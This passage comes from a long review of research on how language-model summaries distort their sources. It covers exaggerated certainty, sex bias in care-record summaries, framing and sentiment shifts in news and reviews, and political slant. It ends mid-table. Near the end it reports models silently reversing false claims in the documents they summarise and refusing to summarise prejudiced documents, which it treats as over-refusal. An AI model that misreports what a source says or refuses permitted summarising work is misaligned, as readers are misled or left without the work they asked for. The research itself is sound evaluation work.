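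Belem and colleagues also had five models rework whole abstracts, including by summarising them. The models made between 11% and 23% of the claims more certain, and increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The imbalance was greatest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which strengthened 21% of claims and weakened about 2%. The 2025 study's recommendation of Claude may therefore not apply to how certain claims sound, at least for the smallest Claude model. Nobody has checked the scoring of whole abstracts against human judgement, so these figures are less reliable than those for single sentences.

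Llama 3.3 is the only model in both studies. It had the worst scores for breadth in 2025, but with single scientific findings it raised and lowered certainty about equally often. Breadth and certainty therefore seem to be partly separate problems.

The advice to use a low temperature didn't hold in this study either. At temperature zero, changes in certainty became 9% to 20% more common, mostly because claims became stronger. The two studies used different tasks, models and measures, so both results may be right, but a low temperature doesn't reliably prevent exaggeration.

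Instructions also didn't backfire this time. The researchers added instructions to the original prompt in turn, first to keep the meaning, then to add nothing unsupported, and then to keep the same level of certainty. With all three, the share of news versions that changed in certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. For paraphrases, the instruction against unsupported content, which most resembles the 2025 accuracy prompt, hardly changed the share that became more certain (25.8% before and 24.6% after). The instruction about certainty addressed the problem directly and lowered that share to 19.4%. About 40% of the paraphrases still became more or less certain, so the instruction mainly made the errors more balanced between the two.

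## Care records: the same notes with the person's sex changed

Readers can check a summary against the original paper to see whether it has broadened the findings, but they will find it harder to tell whether it would have described the same illness differently if the patient had been a man. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this with case notes on 617 older people receiving care in one London local authority. Four models summarised each person's notes twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's.

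### Why the notes need two versions

Comparing summaries of men's notes with summaries of women's would show little about a model's bias, because the notes differ too. Steen and Markert demonstrated this problem by running two simple programs on a large collection of news articles that mentioned few women, especially in the sports stories. One program picked three sentences at random from each article, so it couldn't favour either sex. The other was deliberately sexist and picked sentences about men from sports stories and sentences about women from family stories. On a scale where 0 means equal mentions of men and women, the random program scored 0.15 and the sexist one 0.02. The random program looked more biased because it reproduced the imbalance in the articles, whereas the sexist one raised the share of women in the family summaries and had few women to leave out of the sports summaries.

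A counterfactual test avoids this by changing one attribute of a person and keeping everything else the same. It measures the average difference within pairs:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y(x_i,\text{male})-y(x_i,\text{female})\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is one person's notes and $y$ is whatever the researcher counts in the summary, such as words about physical health. The male and female versions of the notes list the same illnesses, so the illnesses can't create a difference. A model may by chance mention more of them in one summary than in the other, but over hundreds of pairs that roughly evens out. Any systematic difference that remains must come from the summariser treating "Mr" and "he" differently from "Mrs" and "she".

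Rickman used descriptions of people's needs, 200 to 500 words long, that social workers had written between 2010 and 2020. Rickman excluded notes that wouldn't describe a comparable situation with the sex changed, such as those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy. Llama 3 corrected the spelling and punctuation, then rewrote each note for the other sex. Rickman kept a pair only if both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, ignoring words such as "woman".

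The summarisers were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019. Each model summarised both versions of each note at six length limits, from 50 tokens to no limit, which produced 29,616 summaries in all. Rickman then counted words on four themes, one of which was subjective language, such as "dirty" or "rude".

### What Gemma changed

| Theme | Gemma: women | Gemma: men | Llama 3: women | Llama 3: men |
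|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used significantly more words about men's physical health, mental health and appearance than about women's. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any theme, and its counts for men and women were within 1.5% of each other. Dozens of individual words differed significantly in Gemma's summaries, but none did in Llama 3's. Gemma used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. It used "despite" more for women (753 times against 478), often to say that a woman was managing well despite her impairments.

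In one pair of summaries, Gemma described the man as having a "complex medical history" that included diabetes and dementia. The woman had the same conditions, but Gemma didn't call her medical history "complex". In another pair, the man went into hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". The woman's summary mentioned the fall and "subsequent health complications".

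Rickman uses "linguistic bias" for cases where a model describes the same facts in different words for men and women, as with "complex", and "inclusion bias" for cases where it includes different facts. Steen and Markert had used "inclusion bias" to describe differences in which people a summary mentions, and Rickman extends it to facts about one person. The hospital pair is close to the border between the two, because the woman's summary still says that she was ill but not what she had. A checklist of diagnoses would catch the missing infection but not the milder description of the medical history.

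With the older models, the summaries for men and women differed mostly in what they included. In one pair, BART wrote that the woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" but wrote nothing equivalent about the man. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that could easily be chance. But Rickman points out that even one such sentence could affect how a social worker sees that woman.

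Gemma's largest difference was in the word "text", which it used 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because its summaries of women more often began with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs". Summaries of men were more likely to start with the man himself. When the limit is 50 tokens, a phrase like that could take the space needed for a diagnosis. This might explain part of the gap in health terms, though Rickman didn't test it.

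### Omission without invention

Gemma may have used more health terms for men because it dropped illnesses from women's summaries or invented them in men's. To find out, Rickman searched all the notes and summaries for 54 medical terms. Across 29,616 summaries, that gave the models about 1.6 million chances to name a condition that wasn't in the notes. The four models did so 18 times in total, 11 times for women and 7 for men.

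The 1.6 million figure makes invention look rarer than it was, because most of the terms had no reason to appear in most summaries. But even one case in every 1,600 or so summaries is far too few to explain Gemma's gap of 674 physical health words, so the drift was mainly omission. The search covered only named conditions, so it would have missed changes in a condition's severity.

Faithfulness scores would miss this kind of drift because they check for unsupported statements and ignore omissions. Asking a model judge to look for omissions doesn't help much. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes of medical consultations, made copies with one error each, and tried eight ways of instructing a judge. The judges scored the flawed copy below the original in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only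 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. The judges did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still found only 37% of the notes with omissions.

Rickman's design avoids this difficulty, because the man's summary shows what the woman's could have included. But it detects only omissions that differ by sex. Llama 3 used fewer physical health terms for either sex than Gemma used for women. The counts don't adjust for length, so Llama 3's summaries may simply have been shorter. Even so, equal treatment doesn't guarantee a full account. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the slightly newer Llama 3.1 scored 7.86 out of 10 for completeness, against 8.26 for GPT-4o and 8.86 for the specialists.

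Omissions are also the more common fault in hospital summaries. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) analysed physicians' comments on 147 summaries by an early GPT-4 and counted 46 reports of missing information and 5 of false information. The tool could read only about 8,000 tokens, which made some omissions unavoidable. But in *OmitEHR*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model that can read more text, still made an average of 5.6 omissions per summary across 25 hospital stays, counting only those that at least one of two clinicians confirmed.

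### How large the differences are

Gemma's summaries of men contained 4.7% more words about physical health and 8.1% more about mental health than its summaries of women. It wrote 3,702 summaries for each sex, so the physical health gap comes to one extra word in every five or six summaries. "Complex" appeared in at most 4.5% of the men's summaries and "unable" in at most about 10%, so most pairs didn't differ in these words, and the published examples are the clearest cases. Rickman tested thousands of words and listed only those with significant gaps, which tends to exaggerate the gaps.

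The expected difference for one person is small, but across all the people a council looks after, the summaries would consistently understate women's needs. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because Rickman also found it in about 400 artificial case notes, again with Gemma and not with Llama 3.

A more general objection to counterfactual tests is that models may react to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed 14.1%. Counting only changed answers could easily make this instability look like bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that changing the patient's sex altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of five commercial models' decisions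 about emergency patients. We can't tell how much of that reflects bias without knowing how many decisions a harmless rewording would have altered.

This objection applies less to Rickman's result, because it is a difference in one direction. General instability should add health terms to women's summaries about as often as to men's. Yang and colleagues confirmed that such a difference can be real even when few answers change. When they made the subject of a short biography female, Qwen3-32B's odds that she was a professor rather than a nurse fell by about 40%, but its final answer hardly ever changed. They also found average differences between demographic groups that were no larger than the effect of paraphrasing, so a consistent direction isn't proof either. Rickman didn't include paraphrased notes for comparison, and adding them would make the finding firmer. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) describes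 another useful control, changing a patient's first name to another typical of the same sex and race.

### Trouble with measuring tone

Rickman also tried to measure whether summaries sounded more positive for one sex, using sentiment scores, which rate text from negative to positive. Rickman checked one of the three scoring programs on the original notes and dropped it at the start because it gave different scores to notes that were identical except for the person's sex. Without that check, the program's bias would have looked like bias in the summaries.

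Scores from the two remaining programs, Regard and SiEBERT, were barely correlated (0.09). As the permitted length grew, Regard scored the summaries as more positive and SiEBERT scored them as more negative. Both scored Gemma's summaries as more positive about women, by 0.007 and 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, and T5's as slightly more positive about men.

Even if the scores were reliable, they wouldn't clearly show which sex the summaries favour. SiEBERT was trained on text such as product reviews and social media posts, where negative words usually express disapproval. In a care record, they may just describe an illness, and a bleak summary could help someone get support. The word counts are therefore much better evidence.

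### Whether the preparation favoured Llama 3

Llama 3 had an advantage because it also prepared the notes. It corrected the spelling, but that probably mattered little because it otherwise reproduced the social workers' text almost exactly. The choice of pairs is a bigger concern, because if changing "Mrs" to "Mr" led Llama 3 to add or drop other words, the pair failed the word count and Rickman excluded it. The remaining notes may therefore be ones where changing the person's sex had unusually little effect on Llama 3's output.

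This can't explain why Gemma treated the two versions differently, because Gemma read the same pairs. Llama 3 could have swapped one word for another without changing the count, but Rickman reports that the theme words occurred equally often in both versions. It is still unclear whether Llama 3 would do as well on notes it hadn't helped to select. Steen and Markert changed names, titles and pronouns by fixed rules, partly because they expected a language model to introduce its own biases into the test documents. Repeating Rickman's test with notes prepared that way would settle the question.

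Evidence from other studies is mixed. Rickman cites *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) as also finding Llama 3 fairer than Gemma, but that study used later versions of Gemma and tasks such as continuing sentences and solving maths problems. Yang and colleagues found that when two Llama 3.1 models decided what care patients needed, the patient's sex had no effect beyond that of paraphrasing. Rickman also cites Zhang and colleagues for a contrary result on summaries of Wikipedia content, but their paper is a benchmark of news summaries, so the reference is probably a mistake.

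*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) offers a more relevant comparison. It gave Steen and Markert's altered news stories to eight models and scored each model from 0 to 1, where higher is fairer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.49, a smaller Llama 0.75, Claude 4 Sonnet 0.43 and GPT-4.1 0.30. Llama 3.1 8B was therefore in the middle of the group, and the larger commercial models weren't fairer. However, summarising news stories is a different task from summarising care records, and the score includes bias in whom a model invents as well as in whom it leaves out.

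### From summaries to care

Councils allocate care according to need, so a summary that understates a woman's needs could delay or reduce her care. Rickman didn't test this, as no social worker made a decision from the summaries. Changes of emphasis can affect readers' choices, but a social worker would normally also meet the person. Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect that meeting to correct the first impression entirely.

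Press coverage went further than the study. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) said that language models, which over half of England's local authorities use, "may be" introducing bias into care decisions. Murray's *AI tools used by English councils downplay women's health issues, study finds* (2025), in *The Guardian*, said that the councils' tools "are downplaying" women's health problems. Rickman tested four models directly, but none of the products that councils use. Gemma and Llama 3 had seven and eight billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and Google has since released several newer versions of Gemma.

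No later study appears to have repeated the test on care records with current models. The closest comparison of several models is about age. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Qwen, Longformer and GPT-4.1 Nano kept information about patients' ages when summarising medical studies. The results varied by model, and the summaries kept this information least well for studies on adults. Doctors need it because a drug safe for adults may harm a child.

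A counterfactual test can't detect some possible biases. One of the physicians in Kahl and colleagues' study noticed that a summary had left out a severe premenstrual disorder, even though the patient's medication had changed because of it. The physician wondered whether the model tended to ignore symptoms that affect women. Changing the patient's sex can't answer that question, because there is no equivalent male patient. Rickman and *EQUITRIAGE* both excluded conditions specific to one sex for the same reason.

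## News and reviews: framing, tone and readers' decisions

Rickman could attribute differences in wording to Gemma because the two versions of each care record matched. A news article has no matching version, so researchers have to check for changes in framing by comparing the model's summary with something else. They have used human summaries, the source itself and deliberately slanted summaries by the same model, and each comparison measures something slightly different.

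### A meat scandal

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, give the example of a BBC story about meat in South Africa. A human summarised it by writing that, according to a study, shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model wrote that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". Both summaries may fit the facts, but only the model's includes a judgement of them. It also leaves out which animals were involved, so readers can't judge how scandalous the story is.

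The study covers 15,499 summaries, by 27 systems, of articles from XSum, a collection of BBC stories with one-sentence human summaries. A summary counts as framed if it presents the story through a recognisable interpretation, for example by using evaluative words, assigning blame or stressing some facts over others. The study labelled each summary by majority vote among three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 nano). An expert in framing analysis also labelled 320 of the summaries and consulted a second expert about the doubtful ones. The models' majority labels matched these expert labels fairly well (kappa of 0.62).

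Pastorino and Moosavi used the expert labels to correct the jury's results. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the jury's "framed" verdicts. They also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had called unframed. If $p$ is the share of a system's summaries that the jury calls framed, the calibrated rate is:

$$\text{calibrated rate}=0.778\,p+0.163\,(1-p)$$

If the jury calls 60% of the summaries framed, the calibrated rate is 0.6 × 0.778 + 0.4 × 0.163, or about 53%.

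Under this formula, no system can score below 16.3% or above 77.8%, even if it never frames a story or always does. A 10-point gap between two systems in the jury's verdicts shrinks to about 6 points. Pastorino and Moosavi report that calibration changed a few rankings, although the formula should keep the systems in the same order.

The correction also assumes that the jury makes the same errors on every system. Suppose the jury labels 60% of the summaries from each of two systems as framed, but experts would confirm 90% of those verdicts for one system and only 60% for the other. The true rates would be about 61% and 43%, but the correction would give both systems 53%. The 320 expert labels, about 12 per system, are too few to check for this. The experts labelled only model summaries, so the jury's error rate on human summaries is unknown, although the study applies the same correction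 to them.

### Training, topic and length

Small, older models such as BART framed stories less often than people did, while larger ones such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama tended to frame them more often. The difference may be partly due to quality, since a badly written summary can be too incoherent to convey an interpretation. But within a family of models, the larger versions framed stories slightly less often, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

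Training seems to matter more. Systems with extra training on XSum had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same systems without it, probably because they picked up the plainer style of the collection's human summaries.

The calibrated rate also varied by topic. For human summaries, it was about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science. Nearly all the larger models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many exceeded it on health and science. Some framing is evidently normal in news summaries, so a rate above zero isn't a fault in itself.

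Length may have made the comparison with people unfair. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, which is surprisingly long for a collection built around single sentences. The human summary of the meat story has 19 words. If the averages are right, some systems wrote whole paragraphs, which have more room for evaluative phrases. Pastorino and Moosavi found only a weak correlation between length and framing (0.19), but they didn't compare texts of equal length.

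The study's biggest gap is that nobody labelled the articles. If the BBC's article called the sale of the meat a scandal, the model kept that framing and the human summary removed it; otherwise, the model added it. The model's summary gets the same label in either case, so the rates measure how often a system's summaries are framed, but not how often the system changes the framing. The systems are also old, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude models of about the same period.

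### Tone before and after summarising

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) compared each summary with its source, using 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini labelled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and a summary counted as changed if its label differed from the source's. This measures sentiment, which is only one part of framing, so a summary could shift the blame from a company to its customers and keep the same label.

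The table gives results from the first version of the paper, dated July 2025. "Up" means the summary was more positive than the source, and "down" means it was more negative.

| Model | Reviews: changed | Up | Down | Interviews: changed | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 24.8% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 7.6% | 7.3% | 22.1% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
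| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 21.9% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 10.7% | 23.8% | 26.2% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, changed the tone of reviews more than twice as often as the other three models, mostly by making positive reviews neutral. The other three made reviews more positive about as often as they made them more negative. Someone who read many of their summaries therefore wouldn't get a much more favourable impression of the products overall, though a single summary could mislead them.

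GPT-4o-mini's own errors could account for many of these changes. When Alessa and colleagues had it predict the star ratings of 500 reviews, it chose the right category (positive, neutral or negative) 92% of the time. If it made independent errors at that rate on a review and on a perfectly faithful summary, the two labels would differ about 15% of the time, which is roughly the rate for GPT-3.5 and the Llama models. The errors probably aren't independent, because the summary of a hard-to-classify review is likely to be hard to classify too. Some of the 8% it got wrong may also be reviews whose stars didn't match their text. The exact rates are therefore doubtful, but the gap between Phi-3 and the other models is more reliable because GPT-4o-mini labelled them all.

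A changed label also doesn't always mean a worse summary. One reviewer liked a Samsung tablet's apps, speed and looks but was returning it because it had too little storage. GPT-3.5's summary mentioned the apps and customisation, then the storage, connection and battery problems, and ended with the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary dropped some of the praise, but "negative" seems a fair label for a review by someone returning the product.

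One of the paper's peer reviewers similarly objected that a slight change of tone can be reasonable editing, and asked how often human summarisers do the same. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should preserve the writer's judgement, which seems right. They acknowledged that they had not compared the models with human summarisers, so it is unknown whether a person would have changed the tone less often.

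In the same replies, from September 2025, Alessa and colleagues added two newer models. Gemma 3 27B changed the tone of 26.5% of reviews and 41.9% of interviews, and Qwen3 4B changed 27.8% and 45.9%. They call these results consistent with their earlier findings, but the rates for interviews are nearly twice as high as before. They also describe the reviews in the replies as the 1,000 longest that would fit, but in the July version as a random sample. If they did use the longest reviews, the rates may not apply to ordinary ones, which are much shorter and have less room for mixed opinions.

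The final version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), reports that models changed the sentiment in 26.42% of cases, up from 21.86% in the July version. Both figures are simple averages over all the models and both kinds of text, and the increase comes entirely from the two added models. UC San Diego's account of the research, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, applies the higher figure to reviews alone, but the average for reviews would be about 22%. None of the six models was a leading one, even in 2025.

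Attempts to prevent the changes made them less common in some models and more common in others. Telling the model to preserve the original sentiment cut Phi-3's rate on reviews from 34.5% to 25.5% but raised Llama 3.2's from 14.9% to 24.0%. The July version reports 15 methods for improving summaries, including different prompts and changes to how the model picks words. On reviews, all 15 lowered Phi-3's rate and raised Llama 3.2's. A prompt that makes one model's summaries more neutral therefore needs retesting before use with another model.

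### Effects on what readers would buy

In the July version, the researchers assumed that a change of tone would affect readers. After the reviewers objected, they tested this with 70 people, using products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Participants read either the original neutral or negative review, or a model's summary that gave it a positive tone. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, participants said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading the summary and 52.3% after reading the review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summary.

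The final version reports that people were 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary. That number is the difference between the rounded figures of 84% and 52%, so it should be 32 percentage points. The relative increase is about 60%.

Both numbers exaggerate the effect of summaries in general, because the researchers chose extreme changes of tone. In the July version, only about 4% of each model's review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. If each of those raised purchases by 31 points and the other summaries had no effect, the average increase would be a little over one point. Summaries that made reviews more negative would presumably lower that average.

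The experiment also doesn't fully isolate tone. The summaries were shorter than the reviews, and a short text may make a product more appealing by leaving out complaints or by being easier to read. A third group reading short summaries with the original tone would have separated the effect of tone from that of length. The statistical test for purchases treated all the decisions as independent, though the 70 participants must have made several each, so the result is less certain than the test implies. A gap of 31 points is still unlikely to be chance. It is less clear how far the result applies to real shopping, where people can usually read many reviews and are spending their own money.

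### Political wording

A change of framing is most likely to cause complaints in political news, where it is also hard to agree on what wording would be neutral. *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, a short paper by Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh from the 2025 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, compares each model's neutral summaries with its own partisan ones. Four models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM 2) wrote a pro-Democratic, a pro-Republican and a neutral summary of each of 20,344 articles about abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights.

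The researchers then measured how well a program could tell the neutral summaries from each partisan set:

$$P=\text{diff}(\text{Democratic},\text{neutral})-\text{diff}(\text{Republican},\text{neutral})$$

If the program told neutral summaries from Democratic ones 80% of the time and from Republican ones 84% of the time, $P$ would be −4 points. A negative score means the neutral summaries were more like the Democratic ones. The average was negative on all five topics, from −2.1 points for LGBTQ+ rights to −3.6 for guns, and the largest single gap was −9.5, also for guns.

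Vijay and colleagues conclude that the models favour Democratic viewpoints, but the scores could have other explanations. A model might write unslanted neutral summaries but exaggerate more when imitating a Republican than a Democrat. The articles may also have leaned one way. The researchers tried to balance the outlets, but the index doesn't compare summaries with their articles. One of their examples is more direct evidence. In a supposedly neutral summary, a model wrote that hoax calls about shootings at New Mexico schools highlighted an "urgent need for gun control". Unless the article made that argument, this is content drift as well as political slant.

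The models also used similar language. Their vocabulary overlapped by 55% in the pro-Democratic summaries and 52% in the pro-Republican ones. On healthcare, for instance, they repeatedly used "universal coverage" for the Democratic side and "personal responsibility" for the Republican side. This suggests that the models associate similar language with each party. The overlap figures cover only the partisan summaries, so they don't show whether the neutral ones are alike.

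*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the leading models behave similarly until they are asked for a slant. Nine models summarised 1,000 political articles, divided equally among left, centre and right according to labels from AllSides, which rates the slant of American news. The prompts asked for a faithful, left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning summary, and Gemini 3 Pro judged the slant of the result. For the five largest models, the table shows how often Gemini's verdict matched the requested slant or, for faithful summaries, the article's label.

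| Model | Faithful | Left | Centrist | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5% | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |

The models were within 3.3 points of one another with the faithful prompt, a gap that could easily be chance, but 51 points apart with the right-leaning prompt. Readers who just want a summary may therefore notice little difference between Grok and DeepSeek, but they could notice a large one if they use a product with hidden instructions to favour one side. When a summary missed the requested slant, Gemini usually judged it centrist rather than slanted the other way.

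The scores for faithful summaries are low, given that guessing would give 33%, but they don't show that the models removed the articles' slant. When the nine models judged the slant of full articles in a separate test, even the best of them, Claude, matched the AllSides label only 48% of the time. A low score for a summary may therefore mean only that the judging model missed the slant. Equal scores also don't mean that the summaries had the same framing, because there are only three labels, and two summaries that blame different people for a strike could both be labelled centrist.

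Kennedy and colleagues attribute the pull towards the centre to safety training that makes models cautious, and suggest that Grok has had less of this training, but they didn't test either idea. Gemini also judged its own summaries, though its summaries didn't get the highest score for any prompt.

### News assistants that choose their own sources

People often get news from a chatbot by asking a question, without giving it an article to summarise. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) compares the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity when used this way. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, translated where necessary, to each chatbot. Journalists rated the 2,709 usable answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact,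 and editorialising (adding words that imply a view not found in the cited source).

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 76% of Gemini's answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of the gap came from sourcing problems, such as missing links or claims that the cited page didn't support. These were significant in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

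These differences don't show how the assistants differ in summarising, because the assistants chose their own sources. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio programme as serious reporting. The answer had the wrong tone largely because Gemini had picked the wrong source, and a model given a news report on the same event might have summarised it well. Editorialising is the rating closest to added framing, but the overall percentages combine it with the other ratings.

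Gemini also lagged the other products by much less in the BBC's own part of the study than across all the broadcasters. In the BBC's part, Gemini had significant problems in about half of its answers and the others in about a third. The BBC's overall share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in its earlier test to 37%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 study in July 2026, but the study's results describe the products as they were a year earlier.

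## Sources that say what the model holds to be false or harmful

Gemini's error began when it selected a satirical source and treated it as news. People also deliberately give models unreliable documents to summarise. A moderator may need to know what a leaflet about vaccines claims, or a lawyer may need to know what a libellous article alleged. A faithful summary then has to report falsehoods, but developers train models not to spread them.

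Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested how models summarise text they hold to be false or harmful. They built FaithConflict, a set of 940 document pairs. In each pair, one document asserts a claim a model should accept and the other asserts a conflicting claim it should reject. They had 22 model versions summarise every document in one sentence.

### Matched documents

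The documents are artificial, average 264 words, and present the claim as the conclusion of a large study by many institutions. The two documents in a pair share a template, so only the claim differs. In one pair, the first document says babies should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden infant death, and the second says they should sleep on their stomachs "for the deepest and safest sleep". If a model reports the first claim but changes the second, the length and style of the document can't be the reason.

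Of the pairs, 386 cover safety topics (health, science and social prejudice), 248 cover plain facts and mathematics, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth, and the other 306 cover contested questions, on which a model shouldn't have a firm view.

The pairs are less closely matched than they sound. One pair contrasts a statement that people of all religions vary widely with a claim that Muslims are criminal and dangerous. The second claim is false, but it is also more specific and more offensive, so a model might be reacting to the insult rather than to the falsehood. Of the 386 safety pairs, 282 concern prejudice.

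A judge model, Qwen-2.5 32B, compared each summary with its document. It counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, with or without a separate disclaimer. The main measure is the difference between two rates:

$$\text{gap}=\text{faithful summaries of accepted claims (\%)}-\text{faithful summaries of rejected claims (\%)}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 99.0% of the documents with accepted claims and 66.7% of those with rejected claims, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. A gap of zero would mean the model reported both kinds of claim equally faithfully.

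Every version had a gap, from 3.8 points for a small Tulu-3 model trained without safety data to 32.3 for Claude. The table shows some of the others.

| Model | Faithful: accepted claims | Faithful: rejected claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 98.5% | 85.0% | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 |
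| Tulu-3 70B | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 |

The gap averaged 30.7 points on safety topics, 16.8 on facts and mathematics, and about zero on contested questions. Models therefore seem to change a claim mainly when they firmly disagree with it.

Each model wrote only one summary of each document per prompt. With 940 pairs, even the smallest gap is unlikely to be chance, but a difference of a point or two between models means little. Relying on one judge model is a bigger risk. In a check of 100 summaries, the judge's verdicts of faithful or unfaithful always matched those of the majority of five people, but those summaries all came from one model.

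Zahraei and colleagues conclude that better models are less faithful to sources they disagree with. In all five families of open models, the larger finished version had the larger gap. The pattern doesn't hold across families: DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than Llama 3.1 70B but has a smaller gap. The results also don't include the leading models of late 2026. The researchers tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in a related experiment, but got empty or unusable output.

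### Different failures behind similar gaps

Tulu-3 70B had a gap of 31.2 points after DPO, almost the same as Claude's. Yet the two models did very different things with the safety documents they rejected:

| What the summary did | Tulu-3 70B after DPO | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the claim, with or without a disclaimer | 36.3% | 42.0% | 60.3% |
| Reversed the claim silently | 46.9% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
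| Refused to summarise | 0% | 46.6% | 1.3% |
| Softened, corrected or otherwise changed it | 16.8% | 10.1% | 23.9% |

A silent reversal reports the opposite of what the document says and gives no sign of the change. For instance, the document says that a study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 5, and the summary says that the study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 4. The arithmetic in the summary is correct, but the reader is misled about what the document says. A refusal is annoying, but the reader can see it and open the document instead. A single failure rate counts the two as equally bad.

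Claude's refusals also depended heavily on the topic. It reported 87.5% of the false claims about health and science, more than GPT-4o (64.4%) or DeepSeek-V3 (76.9%), so it did better on these claims than its overall gap suggests. But it reported only 25.2% of the prejudiced claims, so at least 167 of its 180 refusals on safety topics must have concerned prejudice. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes that refusing harmless requests because they look risky is a known side effect of safety training.

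In 24.4% of its summaries of rejected safety claims, Gemma-3 27B instead reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer. Zahraei and colleagues count these summaries as faithful, which is reasonable because the reader learns what the document says and that the model disputes it.

The paper's distinction between a disclaimer and a failure is very fine, though. A bracketed note that a claim contradicts standard theory counts as faithful, while a sentence beginning "However" that gives the correct answer counts as a failure. Claude added corrections of the second kind to 23.4% of its summaries of false facts and mathematics. These corrections are hard to miss, so they don't fit the paper's description of models silently overriding their sources.

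The judge's instructions also count "according to the document" as softening a claim, though in most summaries the phrase is ordinary attribution. This doesn't change the gap if a model uses the phrase equally often for claims it accepts and claims it rejects. A model that uses it only for claims it rejects does shift the emphasis, but that is a much milder change than reversing the claim.

### What each training stage adds

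Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 come from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes versions of its models from several points in training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training with DPO follows, and the last stage rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The table shows the gap, in points, after each stage.

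| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
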